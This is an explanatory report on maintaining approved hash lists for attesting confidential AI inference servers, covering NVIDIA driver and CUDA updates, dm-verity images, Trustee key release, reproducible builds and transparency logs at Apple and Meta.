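NVIDIA fixed security flaws in its drivers at least three times between January and September 2026. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (GPU Display Driver) Product January 2026 Security Update Advisory* (2026) lists version 535.288.01, which NVIDIA released on 13 January 2026. NVIDIA's *Version 570.211.01(Linux)* (2026) gives the same date for the R570 update, so both probably contained the fixes.

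The second set of fixes covered 14 flaws, which NVIDIA announced on 18 May. The worst scored 8.8 out of 10 for severity and could let an attacker run code, gain higher privileges or steal data, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*. ASCII.jp's *NVIDIAのGPUドライバーに脆弱性 最新版へアップデートを* lists the repaired Linux versions for NVIDIA's Tesla-branded data-centre products as 535.309.01, 580.159.03 and 595.71.05. There was no R570 version for these products, so operators on R570 presumably had to change branches to get the fixes.

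NVIDIA released two of the repaired drivers on 28 April, 20 days before the flaws were announced: 580.159.03 (NVIDIA, 2026) and the R595 driver (NVIDIA, *Version 595.71.05(Linux)/596.36(Windows)*, 2026). Operators who approved new drivers promptly were protected before the announcement, while those who waited for a security reason to update had to test the driver, approve its hash and install it after the flaws were public.

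The flaws fixed in May also made older entries on an approved list unsafe. One flaw could leak sensitive memory, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-24198* lists every earlier R580 driver for data-centre GPUs on Linux as affected by it. NVIDIA lists seven such versions. An operator who had kept all seven approved would have had to withdraw them, including 580.126.20, which was less than 14 weeks old when NVIDIA announced the flaws.

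A much larger set followed on 30 September. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) reports 98 flaws in the GPU drivers, 63 of them rated high. They affected firmware and the part of the driver that runs in the operating system's kernel, so fixes can change both the GPU's own measurements and the files that the CPU side has to measure. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) lists 615.71.09 among the repaired Linux versions. NVIDIA fixed another 16 flaws in vGPU, its software for sharing a GPU between virtual machines.

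Software above the driver needs security updates too. In May, OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for research, warned its sites about flaws in the drivers and in two NVIDIA products for running models, Triton Inference Server and TensorRT-LLM. It considered the Linux driver flaws the most relevant to its sites.

Some operators may have good reasons to delay a driver update. In *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, a supplier asked whether a financial company had to install the May fix on servers with no outside network connection. An attacker could use the worst flaw only from the machine itself, so the risk is lower on a server that runs only one company's approved programs than on one where strangers can run code. But a company that postpones the update must keep a driver with a known flaw on its approved list, and anyone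 who relies on its attestation has to accept that decision.

### CUDA releases

The CUDA Toolkit contains the compiler and many of the libraries that GPU programs need. NVIDIA released at least eight versions in the twelve months to early October 2026, or about one every six and a half weeks. The eight are versions 13.1, 13.2, 13.3 and 13.4 and the first update to each. NVIDIA dates 13.1 to 4 December 2025 and its first update to 12 January 2026. *CUDA Release Notes* (2026) lists the first update to 13.2 as current on 29 April, and NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit Release Notes* (2026) for 13.3 is dated 27 May. Linux From Scratch, a guide to building a Linux system, lists 13.3.1 as well as 13.0.3, a later update to an older series.

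NVIDIA was already releasing toolkits frequently in 2025, when its dated list shows seven, counting updates. But customers can now update more of the software separately. Since 9 March 2026, NVIDIA has issued patches for cuBLAS, its library for matrix calculations, without waiting for a new toolkit, according to its *CUDA Toolkit 13.2*. The Linux toolkit has not included a driver since version 13.4, according to *CUDA Toolkit 13.4 Update 1*.

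Separate updates let customers fix cuBLAS without replacing anything else, but each patch is one more release for the verifier to approve.

### One AI stack, worked through

Suppose the hospital uses one GPU model and the R580 driver branch, and runs its AI model with PyTorch and an inference server, which passes users' requests to the AI model. PyTorch relies on cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network operations, and NCCL, its library for moving data between GPUs. The hospital keeps each software version approved for six months, and each VBIOS version for a year because updating GPU firmware interrupts service.

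The table uses the release rates above for the driver and the CUDA Toolkit. The other rates are assumptions for the example.

| Component | New versions a year | Versions approved at once |
|---|---:|---:|
| VBIOS | 2 | 2 |
| GPU driver | 14 | 7 |
| CUDA Toolkit | 8 | 4 |
| cuDNN | 6 | 3 |
| NCCL | 6 | 3 |
| PyTorch | 6 | 3 |
| Inference server | 24 | 12 |
| Total | 66 | 34 |

If each version has one hash, the hospital needs 34 component values at a time and has to add 66 a year. If it instead compared one hash for the whole stack, and every version worked with every other, it would need:

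2 × 7 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 12 = 18,144 composite values

Many of those combinations would never run. But the rules about which versions work together vary in how many they exclude.

NVIDIA's compatibility rules allow any of the seven drivers to run with any of the four toolkits. Each toolkit needs a minimum driver version, but newer drivers also run programs built with older toolkits. The release notes for R580 list the whole 13.x series as supported. This compatibility is useful to customers but leaves the hospital with 28 possible pairs.

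Dependencies among the libraries can exclude far more combinations. Suppose each inference-server release requires one version of PyTorch, and each PyTorch version requires one version each of the toolkit, cuDNN and NCCL. Choosing the inference-server release then determines the versions of the other four. Only the VBIOS and driver can vary independently of that choice, so the total falls to 2 × 7 × 12 = 168.

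Firmware requirements further reduce the number of valid combinations. For confidential computing with one R580 release, NVIDIA specifies minimum VBIOS versions for Hopper GPUs, one for the H100 and H200 and others for the H20 and H800. If the hospital's older VBIOS works only with its three oldest drivers, and the newer VBIOS works with all seven, there are ten valid VBIOS-driver pairs instead of 14. With twelve inference-server versions, the hospital needs 120 composite values.

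The number needed depends mostly on whether the hospital follows the dependencies. If it replaced NCCL to avoid a bug and allowed any of the three approved versions with each inference server, the number would rise from 120 to 360. If it ignored all the assumed dependencies among the libraries but kept the firmware rule, the number would be 12,960.

If the hospital kept every software version approved for a year instead of six months, its component list would grow from 34 entries to 66. The number of possible combinations would rise from 18,144 to more than 1.1 million with no restrictions, but only from 168 to 672 with the library dependencies applied and the firmware rule left out.

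Security fixes can shorten the list of approved values. The seven drivers in the example match the seven R580 versions from the first half of 2026, and the three oldest lack the May fixes. If the hospital withdraws those three, it can also withdraw the older VBIOS, which worked only with them. That leaves 30 component values, which form 4 × 12 = 48 valid composite values. A stricter operator therefore has a shorter list but less time to install each replacement.

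The assumption of one hash per version may be the least realistic, because a verifier that uses IMA has to check individual files. If each of the 66 releases a year changed 100 files that the server loads, the hospital would have to add 6,600 hashes a year.

### Reference values from NVIDIA

NVIDIA supplies some of the approved hashes through its Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) service, and anyone can query the service's index. A page on the IETF wiki shows entries from April 2025 for GPU drivers, VBIOS versions, network cards and switches. A hospital that adds Blackwell GPUs to its Hopper servers needs two RIM files for the same driver release, one for each chip family.

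The number of driver releases gives a rough idea of how many entries the index needs. NVIDIA's data-centre list had 51 Linux versions from R535 onwards in July 2026, so with one file for each, Hopper alone would have 51 driver entries. But NVIDIA's RIM documentation also mentions entries for drivers 550.113 and 590.16, which are not on that list. VBIOS entries are harder to estimate because their names contain more than the version number, so two GPU boards with the same VBIOS version may need separate files.

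NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists the combinations of GPU, VBIOS version, driver and confidential-computing mode that NVIDIA supports, along with the RIM status for each. An operator can use it to exclude invalid combinations.

NVIDIA's RIM files cover only part of the hospital's work. In the example, the VBIOS and the driver account for 16 of the 66 yearly releases, or about a quarter. The hospital has to find reference values elsewhere for the other 50 releases and for the driver files on the CPU side.

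### When a sound GPU fails

A published list can also be wrong about a healthy machine. NVIDIA found this out after it introduced a repair for certain Hopper GPUs, which use HBM3 memory. If a test finds a faulty memory channel before the customer returns the GPU, the diagnostic software can permanently disable that channel by programming fuses in the chip. The GPU then continues to work normally, and NVIDIA has fewer units to replace.

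Switching off the channel also changes the hardware measurements that the GPU reports during attestation. Drivers before r550.127.05 did not recognise the new values, so NVIDIA warned customers that repaired GPUs might fail with a measurement mismatch. Its advisory lists driver versions 550.54.14, 550.54.15, 550.90.07, 550.90.12 and 550.113 as affected.

NVIDIA emphasised that these failures did not indicate a security flaw. It advised customers to install r550.127.05 or later, which handles repaired GPUs correctly. Customers who had the problem before updating could use the advisory to help show their security teams that a known hardware change had caused it.

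An operator could have met this problem without changing any software. If the hospital had approved driver 550.90.07 and kept using it to avoid revising its list, a routine repair could still have made one of its GPUs fail, and the fix would have been an unplanned driver update. The hospital would then have had to approve the new driver's files, even though nobody had found a flaw in the old ones.

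A repaired GPU and a tampered one could produce the same kind of error, so security teams can't assume from the advisory that a repair caused the mismatch. The hospital could check its maintenance records to see whether anyone had run the repair, then update the driver and repeat the attestation. If it ignored mismatches on Hopper GPUs, it might miss an attack.

Google Cloud documents another false failure on its confidential VMs with GPUs, where attestation can fail because the measurement at index 9 does not match. Google tells customers to stop the VM completely and start it again, because rebooting from inside the VM does not help. It says it is working on a fix with NVIDIA. Google does not explain the cause, but the workaround suggests that some state in the GPU survives a reboot but not a full stop. A customer whose servers restart automatically after updates could find that an approved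 machine no longer passes, even though no file on it has changed.

When there is a mismatch, NVIDIA generally advises users to reset the GPU, reload the driver and try again. If the problem persists, they should stop using the device or software and report the failure to the machine's owner. The *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists wrong settings, an altered device, altered software and harmful activity as possible causes. This advice is reasonable for an occasional error, but a large data centre needs a routine procedure even for rare false failures. If one GPU in 1,000 failed after each monthly restart, an operator with 10,000 GPUs would have ten failures to investigate every month.

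### How AI servers differ from PCs

The example AI stack gets 66 new versions a year, compared with 39 new component values for the earlier fleet of five PC models. Both totals depend on assumed release rates, so the difference is not a measurement. The comparison does show that having fewer kinds of hardware does not necessarily make the approved list change more slowly.

AI servers have less variety than PCs in the hardware that matters to attestation. NVIDIA publishes the reference values for its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs in one format, and one of its data-centre drivers supports six H-series products and many other GPUs. Product variants can still need their own VBIOS values. New GPU generations will add more values, and NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit 13.4 Adds Windows on Arm Support* already announces preview support for the next generation, Rubin.

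The servers around the GPUs can vary more. The financial company in the forum post had GPUs in five models of Dell server. If it used TPM attestation on the physical machines, it would need reference values for the firmware of all five, much as it would for five models of PC. Confidential VMs avoid most of this because the launch measurement covers the virtual machine's firmware instead of the server's. Two different servers can therefore start the same VM with the same measurement, as long as the cloud provider supplies the same virtual firmware on both.

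An AI company that runs its own servers chooses their software and can stop employees from adding their own programs, which the bank could not do with its customers' PCs. A customer that rents a server, such as the hospital, can choose the driver inside its VM, but the cloud provider normally decides when to update the GPU's VBIOS. If the provider updates it before the hospital accepts the new version, attestation fails. The provider may be unable to undo the update, since NVIDIA does not support downgrading the HGX Hopper firmware from version 1.8.0 to version 1.7.1 or earlier.

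Custom software can outweigh all these advantages. If an AI company builds a private version of its inference server every working day and deploys every build, it creates about 250 new hashes a year, nearly four times as many as all the suppliers' releases create in the worked example. Only whoever built the software could supply those hashes, as with Asad and Grunseid's modified SGLang.

Companies also adapt models to particular tasks. If the hospital maintains 20 adapted versions of its model and updates each monthly, it produces 240 new sets of weights a year. Each set may also need its own settings, and possibly its own GPU programs, to run efficiently. If the hospital chooses a new block size for one calculation, the hash of its settings file changes even though every supplier's software stays the same.

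The hospital can record such hashes automatically when it builds the software or finishes training the model. But another organisation that has to trust the hospital's server would receive 240 unfamiliar model hashes a year, and NVIDIA could not tell it what was in any of the models.

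## Does packing the whole stack into one image shrink the list?

The hospital in the worked example needs 34 component values because it approves each driver, library and framework separately. It could instead build one version of each into a read-only disk image and approve a single hash of that image. That hash is a composite value, but the combinations no longer multiply, because every server starts the same one. The hospital needs one entry for each image it accepts.

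This is the strongest reason to expect that AI servers will avoid the trouble PCs had. Few PC owners would accept a computer they couldn't install anything on, but a server that only runs one model needs no new programs between updates.

### From a disk to one hash

The image hash is useful only if it reaches the signed report. *SNPGuard* (2024), a paper on an open-source tool for AMD's SEV-SNP, describes extending the launch measurement beyond the guest firmware to the kernel, the initial RAM disk (initrd) and eventually the root file system.

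Operators commonly use dm-verity for the file system. When the hospital builds its image, a program divides the disk into blocks, typically of 4,096 bytes, and hashes each one. A block of that size holds 128 SHA-256 hashes, so the program packs the hashes into new blocks, hashes those, and repeats this until one block is left. The hash of that block is the root hash. An 8-gigabyte image has about 2.1 million blocks. Their hashes fill 16,384 blocks, the hashes of those fill 128 blocks, and the hashes of those fill one.

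The server stores this tree of hashes, and the verifier needs only the root, not a separate hash for every block as with Terra.

The kernel checks each block every time a program reads it, rather than checking the whole disk at start-up. It hashes the block and compares the result with the tree, following the branches up to the root if necessary. *Building Trust into OS images for Confidential Containers* (Kulke, 2024) demonstrates this with a file containing the word "CoCo". Kulke changed the word to "DoCo" directly on the disk, and attempts to read the file then failed.

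An attacker who could replace both the disk's contents and the root hash could make them match. The builder therefore puts the root hash on the kernel's command line or in the initrd, and the VM's measurements have to cover whichever one contains it. Edgeless Systems' *Constellation images* describes a boot loader that measures the kernel, initrd and command line before starting the kernel. The initrd then reads the root hash from the command line and uses it to open the disk. If someone alters PyTorch on the disk but leaves the root hash alone, the kernel rejects the altered block. If they also change the root hash, the command line's measurement changes and attestation fails.

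On an Azure VM, a virtual TPM records the kernel and the later stages of the boot. To find reference values for such a VM, Kulke started the same image on a local machine and on Azure. The registers for early boot differed because the two machines had different firmware. He suggested using the registers that matched.

One image can also have several valid launch measurements. On AMD processors, the measurement depends on the kernel, the firmware, the processor model and the number of virtual processors, according to Onidel's *AMD SEV-SNP Expected Launch Measurement Verification*. If the hospital runs its image on two VM sizes and two processor models, it needs four reference values. It can calculate all four in advance from the files and settings, so it does not have to trust that a sample machine is clean.

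With a single hash, the verifier can't tell from a mismatch alone whether the cause is a harmless setting or a malicious library. Sisinni (2021), in *Verification of Software Integrity in Distributed Systems*, instead modified IMA so that each file's measurement includes the identity of the container that loaded it. The verifier can then find the container with the altered file, but it needs reference values for the files again.

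### Containers and start-up settings

Many operators package their AI software in containers rather than in the VM image. Kubernetes starts the containers once the VM is running. Each container image has a digest, a hash that depends on all of its contents. An image may also have a tag such as "latest", but its publisher can later point the tag at a different image, so a verifier has to rely on the digest.

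Confidential Containers, an open-source project, runs each group of containers in its own confidential VM. Kubernetes stays outside the VM and sends commands, such as starting a container, to a program inside it called the Kata agent. The verifier needs evidence that the agent will refuse to start unapproved containers.

One option is to log every command, much as IMA logs every file. Kulke (2025), in *Measurement and Attestation Schemes for Container Sandboxes*, points out that the contents of some commands depend on the surrounding system, so nobody can predict them. Two healthy VMs could produce different logs, as two healthy PCs often did. The project instead gives the agent a policy that lists what it may do. The policy can require an exact container digest while allowing the environment variables that Kubernetes adds automatically, so one policy hash covers every acceptable run.

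Many applications can share a VM image, but each has its own policy, so the operator supplies the policy at launch. The policy's hash goes into a field of the processor's signed report, HOSTDATA on AMD or MRCONFIGID on Intel. A tool from Edgeless Systems writes such policies automatically. It downloads every layer of each container image, computes a dm-verity checksum for each layer, and adds the permitted command-line arguments and environment variables. Confidential Containers can put the policy in a file called init-data, along with other start-up settings such as the address of the server that releases keys. The file's hash is bound to the report in the same way.

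An operator who neglects the policy can undo the benefit of a sound image. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* warns against using the permissive default policy in production. Operators must at least stop Kubernetes administrators from running commands inside the container.

### Releasing a model key with Trustee

In a reference architecture last updated on 1 June 2026, NVIDIA applies these methods to proprietary models that customers buy and run on their own servers. Suppose the hospital buys such a model. The developer delivers it encrypted and wants the key to reach only a VM that the hospital's administrators cannot inspect. The developer is now the relying party, and the hospital's servers have to prove what they are running.

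The architecture uses Trustee, the verifier from the Confidential Containers project. The project's *Attestation with Trustee* describes Trustee's three services. The Key Broker Service receives requests and releases secrets, the Attestation Service checks the evidence, and the Reference Value Provider Service stores the approved list. Anyone who controls Trustee can release the key, so it has to run somewhere the developer trusts.

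Before the first launch, an administrator loads the reference values. The administrator can use a command-line client with their private key, a separate tool that normally expects signed messages, or a Kubernetes configuration file.

When the VM starts, an agent inside it collects the GPU's evidence and puts a hash of it into the processor's report, so nobody can swap the GPU's report on its way to Trustee. The Attestation Service checks the signatures, extracts the measurements and applies an attestation policy that compares them with the reference values. The service then issues a token with a separate result for each device, which can be "affirming", "warning", "contraindicated" or "none".

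The Key Broker Service then applies a second policy to decide whether this token is good enough for the secret the VM requested. A sensible policy releases the model key only if both the processor and the GPU have an affirming result. If they do, the service sends the key over an encrypted channel linked to the fresh evidence, and software in the VM decrypts the model.

Trustee's default release policy is much weaker. It allows any genuine confidential VM to get any secret, whatever software that VM has loaded. An administrator could enter every reference value correctly and still have no protection until they replaced this policy.

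The release policy should also check the init-data. The hospital's administrators could start the approved VM image with a start-up policy that lets them into the container, and the image's measurement would still match. Trustee can compare the init-data hash, or individual settings in the file, with what the developer has approved.

Someone also has to choose which version of Trustee to run. NVIDIA's *Attestation* includes a test installation based on Trustee 0.21.0, but its configuration file fetches whichever container images are tagged "latest". Those images do not match version 0.21.0, so NVIDIA lists exact digests to use instead.

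### The versions an operator has to record

NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* is a form for recording the exact configuration an operator has tested. Some entries already contain version numbers, and the operator fills in the rest. The last column below shows which items the hash of the VM image or container covers.

| Layer | What the operator records | Covered by an image or container hash |
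|---|---|---|
| Server | Model, motherboard, BIOS and management firmware | No |
| Processor | Model, SEV-SNP or TDX mode, firmware, BIOS settings | No |
| GPU | Model, number, firmware, confidential mode, connections | No |
| Kubernetes | Distribution, version, labels, runtime class, network policy | No |
| VM software | Kata Containers 3.29, Lifecycle Manager 0.1.4, guest kernel 6.18.5, virtual firmware edk2-stable202511, QEMU 10.1, image digest, agent policy | Guest kernel and root file system |
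| NVIDIA software | GPU Operator 26.3.1 or later, containerd 2.2.2 or later, driver version | Driver |
| Key release | Trustee version, protocol 0.4.0, policies, key store, reference values | No |
| Application | Container digest and signature, encrypted model, runtime policy | Container |
| Network and storage | Permitted connections, certificate cache, logging | No |

NVIDIA's *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* adds the CUDA version. The operator does not need an approved hash for every row. For example, QEMU runs on the host, which a confidential VM does not have to trust. QEMU's version still matters because NVIDIA has tested only particular combinations.

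The operator also has to test that attestation fails when it should. The form requires trials with an altered guest image, a GPU outside confidential mode and expired certificate data, among others, and the system must refuse access in each. NVIDIA requires the guest image's digest to be in Trustee's list before the service releases a production key.

### One library patch

Suppose an operator runs 40 servers from a single image, A, which contains everything from the driver to the inference server. NVIDIA then releases a patch for cuBLAS, one of the CUDA libraries.

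The operator builds image B with the patched library. Only a few files differ, but their blocks have new hashes, so the root hash changes, and so do the command line and the VM's measurement. The operator tests B, calculates its measurement and adds it to Trustee's list alongside A's. Trustee stores reference values as lists by default, so both measurements can be valid at once.

The operator then restarts ten servers a day on image B for four days. Image A's value has to stay on the list during that time, because a server that crashes and restarts on A must request the model key again.

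If B gave wrong answers or ran slowly, the operator would want to return to A. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* tells operators to preserve "rollback values" when they update the guest image or the inference server, and NVIDIA repeats the instruction in its version of the architecture for a single VM image. The operator can keep A's value on file without leaving it on the active list, where it would let an attacker start the unpatched image and obtain the key.

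When all 40 servers run B, the operator deletes A's value. Trustee will then refuse the next request from a VM that runs A, but it can't take back a key it has already released, so the operator has to find and shut down any remaining VM that runs A. If the flaw could have exposed the key, the developer also has to re-encrypt the model with a new key.

The active list grew from one entry to two and then returned to one. With four valid launch measurements per image, it would have grown from four to eight. An approved list for 40 PCs with different software would have been far longer.

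The list still needs a new entry whenever any component changes. In the earlier example, suppliers released 64 new versions a year, not counting GPU firmware in flash memory, so an operator who rebuilt the image for each one would approve 64 new images a year. Collecting the changes into monthly images would reduce that to twelve, but some servers would run with a known flaw for up to a month unless the operator built an extra image for urgent fixes.

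Large performance improvements are also a reason to rebuild quickly, since few operators would wait a month for them. Asad and Grunseid found that the standard version of SGLang, in one common configuration, lost about 35 to 39% of its speed on a single GPU in confidential mode. With their fixes and a better configuration, the loss fell below 1%.

### A stable base and a changing workload

NVIDIA's Kubernetes design splits the software between a VM image and a container. The VM image contains the kernel, a minimal operating system and the GPU driver. The container holds the inference server and can also hold the ML framework and CUDA libraries. If the CUDA libraries are in the container, an operator can patch cuBLAS without rebuilding the VM image.

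The division saves the most when many applications share a base. Suppose the hospital accepts two bases and 20 containers:

complete images = 2 × 20 = 40

separate values = 2 + 20 = 22

A driver patch for one base would require the hospital to approve 20 new complete images, or just one new base if it approves bases and containers separately. A cuBLAS patch for one container would require approving two new complete images or one new container. If all 20 containers needed the patch, the hospital would have to approve 40 complete images or 20 containers.

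The supplier of a shared base could also provide a reference value for it. According to Kata Containers' *NVIDIA GPU passthrough and Kata QEMU*, the base consists of two files, a standard kernel and an NVIDIA root file system. Operators following NVIDIA's *Deploy Confidential Containers* install the VM images and kernels from a ready-made package, so many customers can start with identical files. The supplier still has to compute and publish the hashes. *Provide reference TEE measurements for the initrd to do remote attestation*, an entry in Red Hat's issue tracker, noted that the company's build system did neither for the initrd. Red Hat has since marked the work as done for version 1.12 of its product.

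Even the "stable" base changes often. Of the 64 yearly releases in the example, 14 are driver releases that would change it, not counting updates to the kernel and the Kata agent. The first full release of NVIDIA's architecture, in May 2026, specified Kata Containers 3.29 (the complete list is in NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*). Release 1.1.0 added support for version 3.31.0 (NVIDIA's *Release Notes*).

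Splitting the image also gives up some control over which components run together, as any list of component values does. For example, a container may run on a base whose driver is too old for its CUDA libraries.

The main advantage may be that different organizations can approve the two parts. NVIDIA or Red Hat could vouch for a base that thousands of customers use, and the model's developer could vouch for the container. Each would still have to decide whether its part deserves approval, because a hash cannot establish that.

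### What stays outside the image

An image cannot include the processor's firmware. Google Cloud warns that on AMD servers, the security processor's firmware can be updated at any time, and that this happens on the host, which the customer does not control. The next attestation report may therefore show a new firmware version even though the customer's image has not changed, so checking for a minimum version works better than checking for an exact value.

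The GPU's VBIOS is also outside the image. The image contains the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, but the GPU measures that firmware again, so a driver update changes the image's hash and also requires a different GPU manifest.

Other code arrives after the VM has started, such as Python files that come with a model and GPU programs that compilers produce while the server runs. dm-verity protects only the read-only image, so it does not check code in writable storage.

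Kulke says that LLM inference and training can run for a very long time, and raises the possibility of measuring them continuously to detect changes. This would need registers that some processors lack. It would also need reference values for code that appears after start-up, which the image's root hash doesn't provide.

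## How can an outsider judge a new image hash?

An operator who replaces image A with image B knows which files changed, but everyone else sees only that one hash has replaced another. Suppose the hospital stops running its own server and sends patient records to another company's AI service. The service can prove that it is running image B, but the hospital can't tell from the hash whether B contains a patched library or a program that copies records.

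The hospital might want to know whether the company shows the same image to everyone, whether the image came from particular source code, and whether someone competent has examined what it does. Each of these can be true without the others. For example, malware can be posted on a public website and match its source code exactly.

### Rebuilding the image from source

If the company publishes B's source code, the hospital can build the image itself and compare hashes. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who repeats it from the same source gets the same bytes. Ordinary builds often aren't reproducible because the compiler writes details such as the time or the name of the build directory into the program. Two builds a minute apart can then have different hashes even though the programs do the same thing.

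Builders therefore have to fix everything that can affect the output, including the exact version of the source and of every library, the compiler and its settings, the dates, the directory names and the order of files in each archive. For disk images, common tools also give each new file system a random identifier, and the standard dm-verity tool mixes a random value, called a salt, into the data before hashing it. A different salt changes the root hash even if every file is identical.

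Linux developers have made good progress on reproducible builds. Debian, from which many other distributions descend, has worked on them for more than a decade, and most of its packages come out identical in the project's tests. Tails, a distribution for people who need privacy, publishes whole disk images that outsiders can rebuild.

Containers for AI models are harder to reproduce. PyTorch's source code is public, but building it for NVIDIA GPUs also requires NVIDIA's compiler, which produces machine code for each type of GPU. To get the same hash, two builders need the same compiler version, the same list of GPU types and the same versions of many libraries.

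Some of those libraries have no public source. NVIDIA publishes the code of NCCL and of its kernel modules, but it distributes cuBLAS, most of cuDNN and the CUDA compiler as binaries. The company building the image can pin such a file by putting its hash in the build instructions, so that the build stops if the download doesn't match. The hospital can then fetch the same file and produce an identical image, as long as NVIDIA keeps that version available. The match shows that the image contains NVIDIA's cuBLAS, but not what source code NVIDIA compiled or whether anyone tampered with its build. An operator can pin the official PyTorch package in the same way, but then nobody has checked that package against its source either.

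*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) shows what an insider can do when nobody can repeat a build. Private Processing runs AI features for WhatsApp, such as message summaries, in confidential VMs with NVIDIA GPUs. The review reported that someone at Meta compiled the virtual firmware by hand and that servers fetched it from internal storage. This firmware checks the hash of the software it starts. An engineer could substitute firmware that compared only the first 4 bytes of each hash instead of all 32. It would behave normally in tests, so Meta would probably approve and publish the new image hash. The engineer could then alter the initrd repeatedly until its hash matched in those 4 bytes, which would take about 4.3 billion attempts on average and is easy for a modern computer.

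An outsider who could rebuild the firmware from its source would get a different hash and know that something was wrong. Meta has since tightened its builds and moved its model server to vLLM, an open-source program. Its images were still not fully reproducible when the reviewers checked the fixes in May 2025. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), published by the reviewers' firm, Trail of Bits, says that full reproducibility "remains challenging". Meta created PyTorch, so it presumably has experience with ML software.

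### Recording a build in protected memory

An attested build can connect an image to its source without a second build. The company builds the image inside a confidential VM:

1. The VM starts from a known builder image, which the processor measures.
2. A program in the VM downloads the source code and tools and hashes them.
3. The VM builds image B and hashes the result.
4. The program puts a hash of this whole record into a report that the processor signs.

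The hospital checks the signature and the builder's measurement, then reads which source and tools produced B. Timestamps and random salts don't cause problems, because nobody has to produce the same bytes twice.

In exchange, the hospital has to trust the processor and the builder image. The builder image has its own hash, which somebody has to judge, but one builder can produce many releases. If the company changes its builder twice a year and releases a new image every week, an outsider has two builders to examine instead of 52 builds to repeat. But a flaw in one builder could affect half the year's images. An outsider also learns no more about cuBLAS from the record than from pinning.

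Meta responded to the review by adding automatic builds and checks on where each binary came from. Hess and colleagues accepted that these controls gave Meta better assurance about its own images. An outsider gains less assurance, because Meta runs the build system and keeps the records.

### Showing everyone the same release

Even with a sound build record, the company could make a special image for the hospital from source code that nobody else has looked at. A transparency log, a public record that the company can add to but not alter, makes this harder to hide. The company enters the hash of every release, and the hospital's software sends data only to servers whose measurement is in the log.

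Many log operators use a tree of hashes like dm-verity's to prove that an entry is in the log, but they combine the hashes in pairs. To prove that entry 3 is in a log of eight, the operator supplies the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The hospital hashes entry 3, combines the result with those three values and checks that it gets the root the operator has signed. For a log with a million entries, the proof needs only about 20 such values. A similar proof shows that a newer root includes all the old entries, so the operator can't delete one unnoticed.

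The check is little use if nobody reads the log. A monitor is a program that downloads each new entry and looks for anything unexpected. The company's security team might run one to find releases it never approved, and outside researchers might run others to learn which images to inspect.

The log's operator could still cheat by showing the hospital a version of the log that contains a malicious image and showing everybody else a version without it. The two versions have different roots, so the hospital can expose the fraud by comparing its root with one that a monitor received. The hospital and the monitor have to compare roots over a channel the operator doesn't control. In some systems, independent organisations called witnesses check and sign each root before anyone relies on it.

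Unmitigated Risk lists several logs of this kind already in use, including those for Google's Pixel phone images and for code packages in the Go programming language. Server firmware makers have not adopted such logs.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple built such a log into Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which handles AI requests too demanding for a user's device. In its launch announcement, which Willison (2024) quotes, Apple promised that devices would send data only to servers that can prove they run publicly listed software. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* also forbids giving staff any way to expand their access while a server is running, for example by loading additional software. Without that rule, a server could start from a logged image and then run unlogged software.

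Apple publishes the images as well as the hashes. According to the text that 9to5Mac quotes, each image includes the operating system, the applications and all relevant executables. It also includes the boot loader and the security processor's firmware, both unencrypted, which is a first for an Apple platform.

Researchers can examine a release on a Mac with Apple silicon and at least 16 gigabytes of memory. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that list the releases, check that the log is consistent, download the binaries and start a release in a virtual machine. Researchers can then change the software, debug it and send requests to demonstration models.

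These tools have limits. The virtual machine uses an adapted kernel and boot process, and AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe* notes that the software has "minor modifications" to run locally. Apple has released source code for only some of the key components, so researchers must work out what the rest does from its machine code.

Publication can also lag behind use. According to a copy of Apple's announcement on the ComputerBase forum, Apple will publish an image within 90 days of logging it, or once relevant software updates are available, if that is sooner. An image could handle requests for almost three months before an outsider could open it. Logs of website certificates are quicker to check because a monitor can read the certificate itself. Apple requires those logs to add a certificate within 24 hours of promising to do so.

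### Meta's Private Processing

Cloudflare, an outside company, keeps Meta's log. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), a white paper that Meta has since revised, describes the steps. Meta archives a new image, sends its hash to Cloudflare and receives a signature showing that Cloudflare has logged it. The server later presents this signature with its attestation report, and the WhatsApp app checks both before it sends any messages.

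The app accepts an image if Cloudflare has signed its log entry, the entry is in the right section of the log, and the image has neither expired nor appeared on a list of revoked releases. Because the app contains no list of approved image hashes, Meta can release a new base image every week without updating the app. But the signature shows only that Cloudflare has recorded the hash, and nobody has to examine the image before phones accept it.

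The phone connects to one VM, the orchestrator, which checks the VMs that run the models. A user who relies on those checks has to trust the orchestrator's code. The user also has to trust the app, which Meta writes and whose source it does not publish.

The log has twelve sections, including ones for base images, containers, models and prompts, so a monitor can see which part of the service has changed. One section is for the "LLM runtime kernel cache", which presumably means saved GPU programs. If so, Meta's log covers code that an ordinary list of files can miss.

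Outsiders can't inspect everything in the log. Meta releases the binaries to "eligible researchers" but keeps the model weights and system prompts private. For those items, outsiders can see from the log that something changed and when, but not what. Hess and colleagues also found that the hash of a private item did not cover its file names. Suppose the log has the hash of a folder with two files, an unused one followed by the real prompt. Meta could rename the files so that the service read the unused one as its prompt, and the hash would stay the same if the files kept their alphabetical order. Meta had not fixed this by the end of the review, though it said its internal controls made an attack less feasible.

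The reviewers found more serious flaws in the checks, and Meta fixed those. The app had accepted entries from any section of the log, including test sections that nobody monitored. It had also accepted old entries indefinitely, so an attacker could have used an old image with a known flaw. Base images now expire after three weeks. Meta publishes a new revocation list every three hours, and each list's signature is valid for 24 hours.

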